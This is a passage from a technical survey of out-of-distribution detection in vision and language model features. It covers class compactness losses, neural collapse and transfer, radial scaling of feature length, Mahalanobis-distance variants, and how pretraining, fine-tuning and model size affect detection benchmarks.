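### Tightening the classes and spreading their means

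*How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced CIDER, which trains unit-length features with two loss terms. A compactness term pulls each image towards a prototype of its class, and a dispersion term pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. Ming and colleagues report better detection than with earlier contrastive losses.

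The two terms affect the geometric measures differently. In the four-vector example, halving the angle within each class raises tolerance from 0.94 to 0.98 and lowers uniformity from 1.27 to 1.12. Turning class B to point away from class A leaves tolerance at 0.94 and raises uniformity to 1.34. A network trained with both terms therefore differs from an ordinary one in at least two respects, and either could improve detection. Separating their effects takes four training runs: one with neither term, one with each term alone, and one with both.

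Normalizing features during training raises a similar problem. In *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, Haas and colleagues (2023) rescaled features to unit length inside the network and reported earlier neural collapse and better detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites the same work for almost the opposite point, that nearly collapsed features harm detection and normalization partly repairs the damage. Normalization helped on both readings, but it removed differences in length and sped up collapse at the same time, so it is unclear from the improvement alone which change was responsible.

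### Better detection with tighter and with looser classes

*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared training methods that have opposite effects on how tightly classes cluster. It measured this by dividing the average distance between features of the same class by the average distance between class means. The paper calls this ratio feature space uniformity, but it differs from uniformity as defined earlier. A high ratio means that classes are spread out relative to the gaps between them.

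Two of the methods use auxiliary images from outside the known classes, here 300,000 photographs without any CIFAR classes. Outlier Exposure trains the network to give uniform outputs on these images. OpenMix, Zhu and colleagues' own method, adds a "reject" class for them and blends each auxiliary image $\tilde x$ with an ID image $x$:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\tilde x$$

OpenMix blends training images with auxiliary images and blends their labels in the same proportions, so an image that is 60% dog photograph is labeled 60% dog and 40% reject. Outlier Exposure lowered the distance ratio, making classes relatively tighter, while OpenMix raised it. A third method, LogitNorm, uses no auxiliary images. It divides the logits by the length of the logit vector during training, so the network cannot reduce its loss simply by making that vector longer.

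The table gives FPR95 for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD columns are averages over six OOD sets. The other two columns give the share of misclassified ID images that the score accepts when it accepts 95% of the correctly classified ones.

| Training | OOD, ResNet-110 | OOD, WideResNet | Misclassified, ResNet-110 | Misclassified, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.69% | 40.83% | 43.33% | 30.15% |
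| Outlier Exposure | 5.28% | 3.49% | 46.89% | 38.78% |
| OpenMix | 39.72% | 16.86% | 39.63% | 22.08% |
| LogitNorm | 29.72% | 12.97% | 56.27% | 46.06% |

Outlier Exposure and OpenMix both improved OOD detection, although one tightened the class clusters and the other loosened them, so the direction of the change does not predict its effect. Both methods also exposed the network to images outside the known classes, which could improve detection regardless of how the clusters changed. LogitNorm improved detection without such images, even though accuracy fell from 94.30% to 92.64% on the ResNet-110.

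Zhu and colleagues argue that features can be either too compact or too spread out. If the classes shrink too far, the network maps most OOD images into the ID region. If they spread too far, ID features become weak and overlap with OOD ones. Misclassified images lie closer to correctly classified ones than OOD images do, so tightening the classes harms error detection sooner than OOD detection. This would explain why Outlier Exposure made errors harder to detect.

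The evidence for this account is a sketch of five invented feature distributions, on which Zhu and colleagues mark the positions of seven training methods. In the sketch, OOD detection improves when the ordinary features become slightly tighter or slightly looser, and gets worse with larger changes in either direction. Almost any result would fit such a curve unless the turning points are specified beforehand. A stronger test would be to train one network with several strengths of a single tightening loss and check whether detection first improves and then declines.

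### The conflict between detection and transfer

Transfer learning reuses a pretrained classifier's features to learn new classes. Researchers usually test it by freezing the backbone, training a new linear classifier on its features and measuring accuracy on the new task. Harun and colleagues (2025) found in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* that stronger collapse in a layer was associated with better detection but worse transfer.

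This is plausible because a detector only has to separate new bird species from the known classes, so it can work even if all the new species have similar features. A classifier for the new species has to tell them apart, which requires variation that training on the original labels never rewarded.

Harun and colleagues use an earlier layer for transfer and a later one for detection, so that no single layer has to suit both. A regularisation term keeps the backbone's features from collapsing, and an added projection with a fixed simplex arrangement encourages collapse closer to the output.

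Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, support the transfer half of this conflict. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay, three random seeds and two optimisers. Every network reached over 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy. ID accuracy predicted transfer to CIFAR-100 and ImageNet only weakly and inconsistently, while networks whose representations of each class had a low effective dimension tended to transfer poorly.

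Effective dimension here is not the effective rank of a covariance matrix. It estimates how many directions each class cloud uses, with more weight on the points that matter most for separating the classes. It comes from a formula for the number of dimensions $N_{\text{crit}}$ to which one can randomly project the features and still have a 50% chance of separating the classes with a linear boundary:

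$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{K\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}$$

$K$ is the number of classes, $D_{\text{eff}}$ the effective dimension and $R_{\text{eff}}$ the effective radius. The utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls towards 0 when classes collapse to points. A low effective dimension makes the known classes easier to separate, so training may reduce it.

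Two published versions of MobileNetV3-Large illustrate the trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and transfer. The newer one has a lower effective dimension (10.06 against 13.07) and a slightly lower utility (0.924 against 0.956). At equal radius, it would need about 20% fewer dimensions to separate the ImageNet classes. It is more accurate on ImageNet (75.27% against 74.04%) but transfers worse to seven of nine other datasets. On aircraft types, for example, its accuracy is 34.86%, against 41.60% for the older version.

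Chou and colleagues compared older and newer weights for 20 architectures in PyTorch. For 14 of them, dimension and utility selected the same version, which transferred better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73.02%). The more accurate version transferred better in only 67 of all 180 comparisons (37.22%), and in about 32% of the same 126. The geometric rule was right in 80 of 99 comparisons for convolutional networks, but in only 12 of 27 for vision transformers.

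Among trained networks of similar accuracy, higher dimension goes with better transfer, but untrained networks also have high dimension and transfer badly. Chou and colleagues varied the learning rate and weight decay, which could affect dimension and transfer separately, so the relationship remains a correlation. They did not measure how well the networks detect unfamiliar images, so their results do not show whether low dimension helps or harms detection.

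### Models trained on a single kind of image

Harun and colleagues' finding that collapse helps detection seems to contradict *Beyond the Class Subspace*, which attributes detection failures to collapse. The difference may come from the training data. ImageNet classes appear in many settings and styles, so the directions that separate them also respond to many kinds of unfamiliar image. *Beyond the Class Subspace* studies networks trained on only one kind of image, such as tissue slides, satellite photographs or food. In a satellite dataset, for example, every class shares the look of a satellite photograph, so features that represent that look do not help predict the label, and the training objective does not favor preserving them.

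The effective rank of the features, calculated from spectral entropy, was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes on six of the eight datasets. In those six, almost all variation lay in the directions that separate the classes. The ratio was about 62 for photographs of rocks and 13 for photographs of household waste, because images within each class varied more.

The proposed remedy uses the broadly pretrained DINOv2 as a teacher. Let $u(x)$ be the teacher's features for image $x$, $\bar u$ their mean, and $P_{\text{cls}}$ the projection onto the directions that separate the class means. The student, usually a ResNet-50, has to predict what remains after removing those directions:

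$$u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I-P_{\text{cls}})\,(u(x)-\bar u)$$

A small extra network $h$ makes this prediction from the student's features $z$. The training loss adds the mismatch to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[1-\cos\big(h(z),\,u_{\text{dom}}(x)\big)\right]$$

Training uses a teacher and an extra network, both of which are discarded afterward. Effective rank rose in 39 of 40 training splits, for example from 8.1 to 15.9 on satellite photographs and from 4.5 to 47.0 on yoga poses.

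The experiments used two kinds of OOD images. Same-domain images came from classes withheld from training, such as an unfamiliar tissue type. Other-domain images came from unrelated collections, including digits, textures and chest X-rays. FPR95 here treats OOD as the positive class, so it counts wrongly flagged ID images. Averages for Mahalanobis distance over the eight datasets were as follows:

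| Features | FPR95, other domain | FPR95, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.55% | 70.12% |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | 13.94% | 59.07% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 32.02% | 80.76% |
| DINOv2 teacher alone | 1.09% | 81.21% |

Teacher guidance improved detection of both images from other domains and unfamiliar classes from the same domain. The teacher alone was nearly perfect on images from other domains but worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on unfamiliar classes. Supervised contrastive training, which aims for tightly clustered classes, made Mahalanobis detection worse on both. With a nearest-neighbour detector, it also made detection worse on images from other domains, but it improved detection of unfamiliar classes, lowering FPR95 from 70.28% to 64.68%. Tight clustering may therefore make one kind of unfamiliar input easier to detect and another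 harder.

It is less clear that the higher rank caused the improvement, because the teacher also passed on information about images that were not in the student's training data. A useful control would train the student on targets that have the same spectrum but no meaningful content, such as residuals taken from other images. If rank alone mattered, these targets should also improve detection.

Teacher guidance lowered a DINOv2 student's FPR95 on other domains only from 22.30% to 21.46%. The paper attributes the small gain to the student and teacher sharing an architecture and pretraining, so the teacher's features added little new information. This suggests that the content of the teacher's features matters as well as how many directions they use. The strength of the guidance also had no consistent effect on detection. On satellite photographs, a larger $\lambda$ improved ReAct but harmed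 SCALE, and many detectors did badly at $\lambda = 0.5$.

With ordinary training, OOD images had more energy than ID images outside the main class directions in 38 of 40 splits. This qualifies the proposed mechanism, since *Beyond the Class Subspace* argues that collapse suppresses the extra directions for ID and OOD images alike, so even Mahalanobis distance cannot use them. Whether a detector can use a small difference depends on the constant it adds to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix. Suppose ID images have a variance of 0.01 in some direction and OOD images have an average squared deviation of 0.04. With an added constant of 0.001, this direction contributes an average of 0.9 to ID scores and 3.6 to OOD scores. With a constant of 1, it contributes 0.01 and 0.04, a difference that other directions would easily outweigh.

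### Discarding feature length after training

Transforming the features of a finished network avoids several of these problems, because the weights, the training data and the classifier's accuracy all stay the same. The simplest transformation rescales every feature vector to unit length before fitting the detector. Cook and colleagues compared their normalizing flow with and without this step. AUROC was as follows:

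| Backbone | Features | Textures | iNaturalist | SUN | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Original length | 86.95% | 49.78% | 60.21% | 58.89% |
| ResNet-50 | Unit length | 98.20% | 81.75% | 78.61% | 72.46% |
| Swin-T | Original length | 87.87% | 89.27% | 82.27% | 79.56% |
| Swin-T | Unit length | 92.94% | 92.15% | 81.96% | 77.02% |

On iNaturalist, rescaling raised the flow's AUROC on ResNet-50 from chance level to 81.75% and narrowed its gap to Swin-T from 39 points to 10. On Swin-T, rescaling barely changed AUROC for SUN and reduced it by 2.5 points for Places. Much of the apparent difference between the two backbones therefore came from how the flow handled feature length.

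Cook and colleagues explain that a flow gives low density to any unusual feature vector, including one that is unusually long. A clear photograph of a cat can therefore look out-of-distribution just because its feature vector is long. With the original features, they found no relationship between the flow's density and either feature length or correct classification. After rescaling, images whose original vectors were longer tended to receive higher density, as did correctly classified images. The direction of a feature vector therefore carries some of the same information about confidence as its length.

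Swin-T probably gains less because its architecture already limits differences in the length of feature vectors. It applies layer normalization, which standardises the values at each image position, before averaging across positions to produce one feature vector. A standard ResNet-50 has no layer normalization.

Rescaling to unit length also changes the overall scale of the inputs, which could affect a flow that trains for only one epoch. A further control would divide every vector by the same average length, correcting the scale but keeping the relative differences in length. If that also raised AUROC, the differences in length would not fully explain the improvement from unit-length rescaling.

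### Why length disturbs a shared covariance

Mahalanobis++ (Müller and Hein, 2025) rescales all features to unit length before computing Mahalanobis distance, then estimates the class means and shared covariance as usual. Janiak and colleagues explain that this helps because differences in feature length can dominate the covariance estimate and make ID and OOD scores overlap more.

A shared covariance assumes that all classes vary in the same directions. If images of one class differ in feature length, their features stretch out along a line from the origin through the class mean, and this line points in a different direction for each class. Let $\hat u_c$ be the direction of class $c$ and $v$ the variance of the lengths. With $K$ equally large classes, differences in length add approximately

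$$\frac{v}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\hat u_c\,\hat u_c^\top$$

to the shared covariance. The detector then tolerates deviations towards every class mean, even for a class whose own features never vary in most of those directions.

Take two classes whose directions are the two axes of a plane. Feature lengths average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and directions vary by about 0.1 radians. Each class has a variance of 9 along its own axis and about 1 along the other, so the shared estimate is about 5 along both. An ID image and an OOD image near the class on the horizontal axis have these Mahalanobis distances:

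| Image | Features | Distance, original length | Distance, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, unusually long | (16, 0) | 7.1 | 0 |
| OOD, unusual direction | (10, 3) | 1.8 | 17 |

With the original features, the detector ranks the ID image as more anomalous than the OOD image. After rescaling, the ID image, whose feature vector was long, lies almost at its class mean. The OOD image is then easier to detect because features within each class vary only slightly in direction. Rescaling would hurt detection if OOD images differed from ID images mainly in feature length, since it would remove that difference.

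Scaling features to unit length improved detection for some of the 12 transformers that Janiak and colleagues tested and worsened it for others. On a CLIP model fine-tuned first on 12,000 ImageNet classes and then on ImageNet-1k, it lowered the average FPR95 from 33.5% to 27.8%. On two vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, it raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7% for the base size and from 25.3% to 28.2% for the large size. It did not affect those two models when the relative Mahalanobis distance was used.

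### Radial scaling

Instead of keeping or discarding length altogether, Janiak and colleagues adjust how much it counts. Their transformation, radial scaling, divides each feature vector by a power of its own length:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta}, \qquad \|\phi_\beta(z)\| = \|z\|^{1-\beta}$$

Each vector's direction stays the same. Setting $\beta = 0$ keeps the original features, and $\beta = 1$ gives every vector unit length. Vectors of lengths 10 and 40 have lengths of 3.2 and 6.3 at $\beta = 0.5$, and 100 and 1,600 at $\beta = -1$. At $\beta = 2$ the longer vector becomes the shorter one, with lengths of 0.1 and 0.025.

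For a small change in a vector of length $r$, the effect on distances is

$$\|d\phi_\beta\|^2 = r^{2(1-\beta)}\left[(1-\beta)^2\left(\frac{dr}{r}\right)^2 + d\theta^2\right]$$

where $dr$ is the change in length and $d\theta$ the change in angle. At $\beta = 0.5$, the squared relative change in length counts a quarter as much as it does in the original features. Both the distances to nearest neighbours and the within-class covariance depend on this balance, so local intrinsic dimension and the within-class slope change with $\beta$.

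Janiak and colleagues use those two quantities to choose $\beta$ without OOD images. For each value on a grid from −2 to 2, they transform held-out ImageNet training images and compute the product from their survey, $P(\beta) = \text{LID}_{50}(\beta)\cdot|s(\beta)|$. They then pick the value inside the grid at which the product lies furthest from the average of its two endpoint values:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_{-2<\beta<2}\left|P(\beta)-\frac{P(-2)+P(2)}{2}\right|$$

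If the curve rises and then falls, this selects its peak. If it falls and then rises, it selects the lowest point. They refit the Mahalanobis detector to the transformed features and use the same $\hat\beta$ for all five OOD sets. FPR95, averaged over those sets, was as follows:

| Backbone | Original length | Unit length | Chosen $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet-12k then ImageNet-1k | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
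| DeiT3-L, ImageNet-21K then ImageNet-1k | 36.6% | 34.2% | 33.4% |
| EVA02, ImageNet-21K then ImageNet-1k | 40.8% | 38.2% | 39.5% |
| ViT, ImageNet-21K then ImageNet-1k | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| ViT-L, ImageNet-21K then ImageNet-1k | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| Average of all 12 backbones | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |

The chosen $\beta$ did better than both fixed settings on seven of the 12 backbones. Its average advantage over unit length is only 0.7 points, and more than two thirds of that comes from the two ViTs that unit length harmed. A paired test across backbones gives $p \approx 0.08$, so this advantage could be due to chance. The rule helps mainly by avoiding normalisation for models that are better off without it. With the relative distance, the averages were 37.2% for the original features, 36.1% for unit length and 35.8% for the chosen $\beta$.

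The best $\beta$ also varies between OOD sets for the same model. Any rule that uses only ID images gives one value per model, so that value cannot be best for every OOD set.

### A correlation that reverses within a model

In the cross-model survey, a lower product went with better detection. But when Janiak and colleagues vary $\beta$ within a single model, the product usually rises and then falls, and their rule picks the highest value. Only a few models, such as the ViTs, show the opposite curve, and for these the rule picks the lowest value.

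Someone who used the survey to choose $\beta$ would pick the value with the lowest product. Suppose a model has products of 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.09 at $\beta = -2$, 0, 1 and 2. They would pick −2, which cubes every length and so greatly exaggerates the differences in length between images. Someone following Janiak and colleagues' rule would pick 1, where the product is highest and those differences disappear.

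The two patterns can coexist because different things vary in the two comparisons. Between models, the product changes along with pretraining, model size and the number of features, while within a model it changes only because length is given more or less weight. Changing the product through length can therefore have a different effect from changing it through pretraining.

Janiak and colleagues try to connect the patterns through their measure of instability, the variance of the log distance across ID images. As $\beta$ rises, instability increases in a ViT but decreases in BEiTv2 and CLIP models, so no single direction of change can suit all of them. They approximate each model's instability curve with three coefficients:

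$$\hat I(\beta) = a\,\log \text{LID}_k(\beta) + b\,|s(\beta)| + c\,\text{curv}(\beta)$$

The last quantity measures how far the log-spectrum departs from a straight line. Because $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted separately for each model, the same geometric change can raise the predicted instability in one model and lower it in another. Even with separate fits, the median rank correlation between the fitted and actual curves was only 0.54. The interquartile range was 0.67, so the approximation works well for some models and badly for others.

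It also does not fully explain why a peak is the right choice for most models and a trough for others. Computing the curve and applying the rule require only ID images, but detection results are needed to show whether the peak or the trough is useful. Testing the rule on new model families would show whether the match between shape and target holds beyond the models that motivated it.

### Feature length as a cause

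Radial scaling gives stronger causal evidence than a new training loss does. For any $\beta$ other than 1, the transformation is invertible because the new length determines the old one, so the transformed features contain the same information. Any change in FPR95 after refitting the same detector must therefore come from how the detector uses the features, not from a change in what the network has learned.

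This evidence concerns how the detector handles length, not the product used to choose $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ alters the local dimension, the slope, the class means and the distances of OOD images all at once. Janiak and colleagues also altered parts of the calculation separately, for example by randomly rotating the deviations from class means or by changing the eigenvalues while keeping the directions fixed. The variability of the scores changed as their formula predicts, which confirms the algebra. Showing that variability matters for detection would require also measuring FPR95 after each of these changes.

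A property can affect detection within every model without explaining why some models detect better than others. Rescaling did not bring the 12 transformers' results closer together. It should have done so if feature length were the main reason they differ, as Müller and Hein's explanation would suggest. The standard deviation of FPR95 across the 12 backbones is 5.7 points with the original features, 5.8 with unit length and 6.4 with the chosen $\beta$. Radial scaling changes the FPR95 of the worst backbone, a ViT trained only on ImageNet-1k, from 45.7% to 45.5%. The best, a larger ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, stays at 25.3%.

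## Comparisons of backbones: architecture, pretraining data, fine-tuning and size

The worst and best of those 12 backbones are both vision transformers, but they differ in size and pretraining data. A third network in Janiak and colleagues' survey has the size of the worst and the pretraining of the best. Its average FPR95 with plain Mahalanobis distance is 35.7%, about halfway between theirs, so the extra data and the extra size each account for about ten percentage points.

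Most comparisons change more than one factor at a time. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) showed early on that fine-tuning a large pretrained transformer can improve near-OOD detection, even with simple detectors such as maximum softmax probability (MSP) and Mahalanobis distance. But such a transformer differs from an older convolutional network in architecture, pretraining data, fine-tuning and size.

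### Convolutional networks and transformers

The best-controlled test of architecture is still Krumpl and colleagues' comparison, in which ViT-B/16s detected no better than ResNet-50s trained on the same images.

*Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection* (2025) reports that torchvision's newer "v2" weights detect out-of-distribution inputs worse than its "v1" weights, for both convolutional networks and transformers, mainly because of label smoothing and MixUp. Comparing a v1 ResNet with a v2 transformer therefore mixes the effect of architecture with the effect of the training recipe.

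Architecture may matter more for which detector works. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, ran 20 scores on VGG-13, an older convolutional network, and on a fine-tuned ViT. The ID data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far by distance in CLIP's feature space. They also compared OOD images only with correctly classified ID images, so that a detector gained nothing by flagging ordinary mistakes. The leading detectors included:

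| OOD images | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | Reconstruction error, ViM, NNGuide, largest logit |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual, ViM |

CTM uses the angle between an image's features and the class means. Reconstruction error and residual both measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the ID data. ViM turns the length of that leftover part, $R(z)$, into the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class and reports its probability:

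$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \frac{e^{v}}{e^{v}+\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}}, \qquad v = \alpha\,\|R(z)\|$$

The constant $\alpha$ gives $v$ the same typical size as the largest logits of the training images. *ViM* (2022), which introduced this detector, likewise found that ViM and Mahalanobis distance were the two best detectors on a ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-1k as ID data.

However, VGG-13 was trained from random weights, whereas the ViT was pretrained. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that the fine-tuned ViT retains variation from pretraining, while the VGG features are closer to neural collapse. If so, the preference for residual-based scores may come from pretraining as much as from architecture. Training a ViT from scratch on the same four datasets would help separate the two effects.

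### Clipping and pruning on transformers

ReAct clips each feature $z_i$ to $\min(z_i, c)$ before computing the energy score. This suits a ResNet, whose features are never negative, because only large positive features can add much to a class's logit. In a transformer, large negative features can too. For example, a feature of 3 with a weight of 2 adds 6 to a logit, and so does a feature of −3 with a weight of −2. Clipping at $c = 1$ reduces the first contribution to 2 but leaves the second at 6.

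Pruning has a similar problem. A detector that keeps only the largest of the features 4, 0.1 and −3 discards the −3 along with the 0.1, although the −3 may affect the logits almost as much as the 4.

Layer normalization, which a standard ViT applies just before its final layer, also limits how extreme activations can be. Before the learned scale and shift, the squares of a feature vector's $d$ values sum to $d$. One activation can be unusually large only if others are smaller, so an OOD image cannot stand out by having large activations across the whole vector.

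*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study what sets OOD images apart on a ViT-B/16. The autoencoder rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few active units from a much larger set. ID images of a class strongly activated a small group of units specific to that class. OOD images that the ViT assigned to the same class activated the same group, but more weakly and more evenly. A detector that looks for excessively large activations would miss this kind of difference, although the autoencoder's units are not the raw features that ReAct clips.

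Clipping activations with ReAct still works on some transformers, so the type of architecture alone does not rule it out. In *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) set ReAct's ceiling separately for each network so that it affected 1% of the training activations. For one group of ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K with light augmentation and no dropout, FPR95 on NINCO was 34% to 37% with ReAct and 43% to 46% with the largest logit as the score.

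### ImageNet-21K, CLIP and DINO

Two pairs of base-size transformers in Janiak and colleagues' results differ mainly in whether training on ImageNet-21K came before ImageNet-1k. Average FPR95 over the five OpenOOD sets was as follows:

| Detector | ViT, 1k only | ViT, 21K first | DeiT3, 1k only | DeiT3, 21K first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 50.4% | 40.7% | 59.2% | 64.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 50.0% | 47.7% | 47.5% | 37.0% |
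| ViM | 53.0% | 36.1% | 47.2% | 37.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 45.7% | 35.7% | 43.3% | 37.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 44.9% | 37.6% | 40.8% | 36.6% |

With broader pretraining, the four detectors that use the features directly improved in both the ViT and DeiT3 pairs. The largest-logit detector improved on the ViT but got worse on DeiT3.

Müller and Hein reached a similar conclusion with 296 ViTs. Of these, 222 were trained with labels on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21K, and the rest started from CLIP. ImageNet-21K pretraining combined with Mahalanobis distance gave the best results on NINCO, with an FPR95 below 30%.

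The evidence on CLIP is contradictory. In Müller and Hein's tests, feature-based detectors on CLIP models commonly had an FPR95 above 90%, and the largest logit did best. Janiak and colleagues report the opposite order on NINCO for a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, with an FPR95 of 47.6% for Mahalanobis distance and 79.4% for the largest logit. Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP's cosine-based training gives the features a structure that does not suit feature-based detectors. But both sets of models had that kind of training, so the particular checkpoints or fine-tuning methods probably matter too, and knowing that a model was pretrained with CLIP is not enough to choose a detector.

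*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares three generations of base-size DINO models, using the marginal Mahalanobis distance on frozen features. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, AUROC rose from 76.1% for the first DINO to 82.9% for DINOv2 and 99.0% for DINOv3. With CIFAR-100 as OOD data, it rose from 89.5% to 95.2%, then fell to 92.3%. The generations differ in training method as well as data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

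### Pretraining on the "unfamiliar" classes

If familiarity with the test classes explained the whole benefit of ImageNet-21K pretraining, SSB-hard should improve most, because all of its categories come from that collection. The table breaks down the same two pairs and shows by how many points FPR95 fell with ImageNet-21K pretraining:

| OOD set | ViT, plain | ViT, relative | DeiT3, plain | DeiT3, relative |
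|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 14.8 | 14.5 | 10.2 | 8.5 |
| NINCO | 15.2 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| SSB-hard | 8.4 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.7 | 8.8 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Textures | 5.7 | 2.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 |

Detection improved less on SSB-hard than on iNaturalist in every column, partly because about 42% of SSB-hard images contain a known object, so a good detector should accept them. If the ViT accepts 95% of those images both with and without the extra pretraining, FPR95 on the remaining images fell by about 14 points with the plain distance, roughly as much as on NINCO and iNaturalist.

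These two sets also overlap with ImageNet-21K, which includes many plants and animals. Detection on Textures, the set least related to object categories, improved little or not at all in three of the four columns. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from having learned the test classes or closely related ones. A direct test would be to remove those classes from ImageNet-21K, pretrain again and measure how much of the improvement remains.

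*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) objects that such tests of pretrained networks measure how much a network retains from pretraining. It therefore tested a pretrained ViT-B/16 on handwritten digits and house numbers, with six randomly chosen digits as the known classes and the other four as unknown. The ViT did worse than networks trained from scratch. This supports the objection, but digits look very different from most ImageNet photographs, so the ViT's features may simply be poorly suited to them.

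Overlap between pretraining data and out-of-distribution test data is a flaw only for some uses. A network that has learned thousands of plants is better at noticing an unfamiliar plant among garden tools, which is useful in practice. But the benchmark result is misleading if the network will instead face unfamiliar inputs that pretraining did not cover, such as a new industrial part. Overlap is also harder to check for DINOv2 and DINOv3, because they learned from about 142 million and 1.7 billion images, respectively, without class labels.

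### Before and after fine-tuning

Two of Janiak and colleagues' networks appear both before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. Both had already learned the labels of ImageNet-21K. Their average FPR95 was:

| Backbone | Plain, before | Plain, after | Relative, before | Relative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 53.2% | 35.7% | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| EVA02 | 56.5% | 40.8% | 36.7% | 40.3% |

With the plain distance, the ViT performs 17.5 points worse without fine-tuning. Switching to the relative distance recovers 13.4 of those points without further training. For EVA02, the switch recovers the whole gap, and the network performs better without fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k than with it.

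This is likely because features learned for more than 20,000 classes vary in many directions that do not separate the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes, and the relative distance largely cancels this variation. DINOv2, which was trained without labels, does better with the plain distance. In its feature space, OOD images may lie far from the ImageNet data as a whole, and the relative distance subtracts that information.

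How a network is fine-tuned can matter as much as whether it is. Müller and Hein tested Mahalanobis distance on 27 versions of ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, each fine-tuned with two learning rates. Besides NINCO they used 17 sets of synthetic images, such as noise, that any detector should reject. The averages below group the networks by learning rate and by weight decay, a penalty on large weights during pretraining:

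| Weight decay | Learning rate | Accuracy | FPR95, NINCO | FPR95, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 83.3% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 82.7% | 38% | 52% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 83.1% | 36% | 24% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 83.1% | 38% | 58% |

Accuracy and the NINCO results give little sign of the failure in the last column. With the higher learning rate and Mahalanobis distance as the detector, even the best of the 27 networks accepted 27.5% of the synthetic images as familiar. With the largest logit as the detector, no network accepted more than 2.3% at either learning rate, so the problem lies in how Mahalanobis distance uses the features.

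Müller and Hein hypothesize that stronger weight decay gives the features a helpful structure during pretraining and that a small learning rate preserves it. Before fine-tuning, average FPR95 on NINCO was 51% with the stronger weight decay and 70% with the weaker one, which fits the first part of the hypothesis. Fine-tuning improved detection on NINCO for every network, but with the higher learning rate it worsened detection on the synthetic images for four of them.

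### Larger models and simpler detectors

Among ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, larger models did better with every detector that Janiak and colleagues tried. Average FPR95 for the small, base and large models fell from 53.8% to 47.7% to 34.3% with nearest neighbour, and from 44.4% to 40.7% to 29.8% with the largest logit. DeiT3 gained much less from size. Between its base and large versions, FPR95 fell only from 37.6% to 36.6% with the plain Mahalanobis distance, and rose by one point with the relative distance.

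Barkley and colleagues asked whether size also makes the choice of detector less important. They kept every backbone frozen and used no class labels. The simple detector was the marginal Mahalanobis distance. The complex one, ReSCOPED, trains a diffusion model with about eight million parameters on the ID features. From this model it estimates $s(z)$, the gradient of the log density at a feature vector, and computes

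$$T(z) = \frac{\|s(z)\|^2}{-\operatorname{tr}\nabla s(z)}$$

If features follow a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, then $s(z) = -z$ and $T(z) = \|z\|^2/d$, which is close to 1 for typical points. ReSCOPED flags an image if its $T$ is rare among ID images, whether too high or too low.

They tested DINOv3 in three sizes, with roughly 20, 90 and 300 million parameters, on 200 ImageNet classes with SSB-hard and NINCO as OOD data. For language they used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In one language test the ID texts were film reviews from the SST collection and the OOD texts came from other collections. In the other, CLINC150, the OOD texts were requests outside the set that a digital assistant knows. AUROC was as follows:

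| Backbone | Test | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | ImageNet-200 | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| DINOv3 base | ImageNet-200 | 79.7% | 83.4% |
| DINOv3 large | ImageNet-200 | 88.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | SST | 93.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | SST | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | SST | 95.1% | 94.9% |
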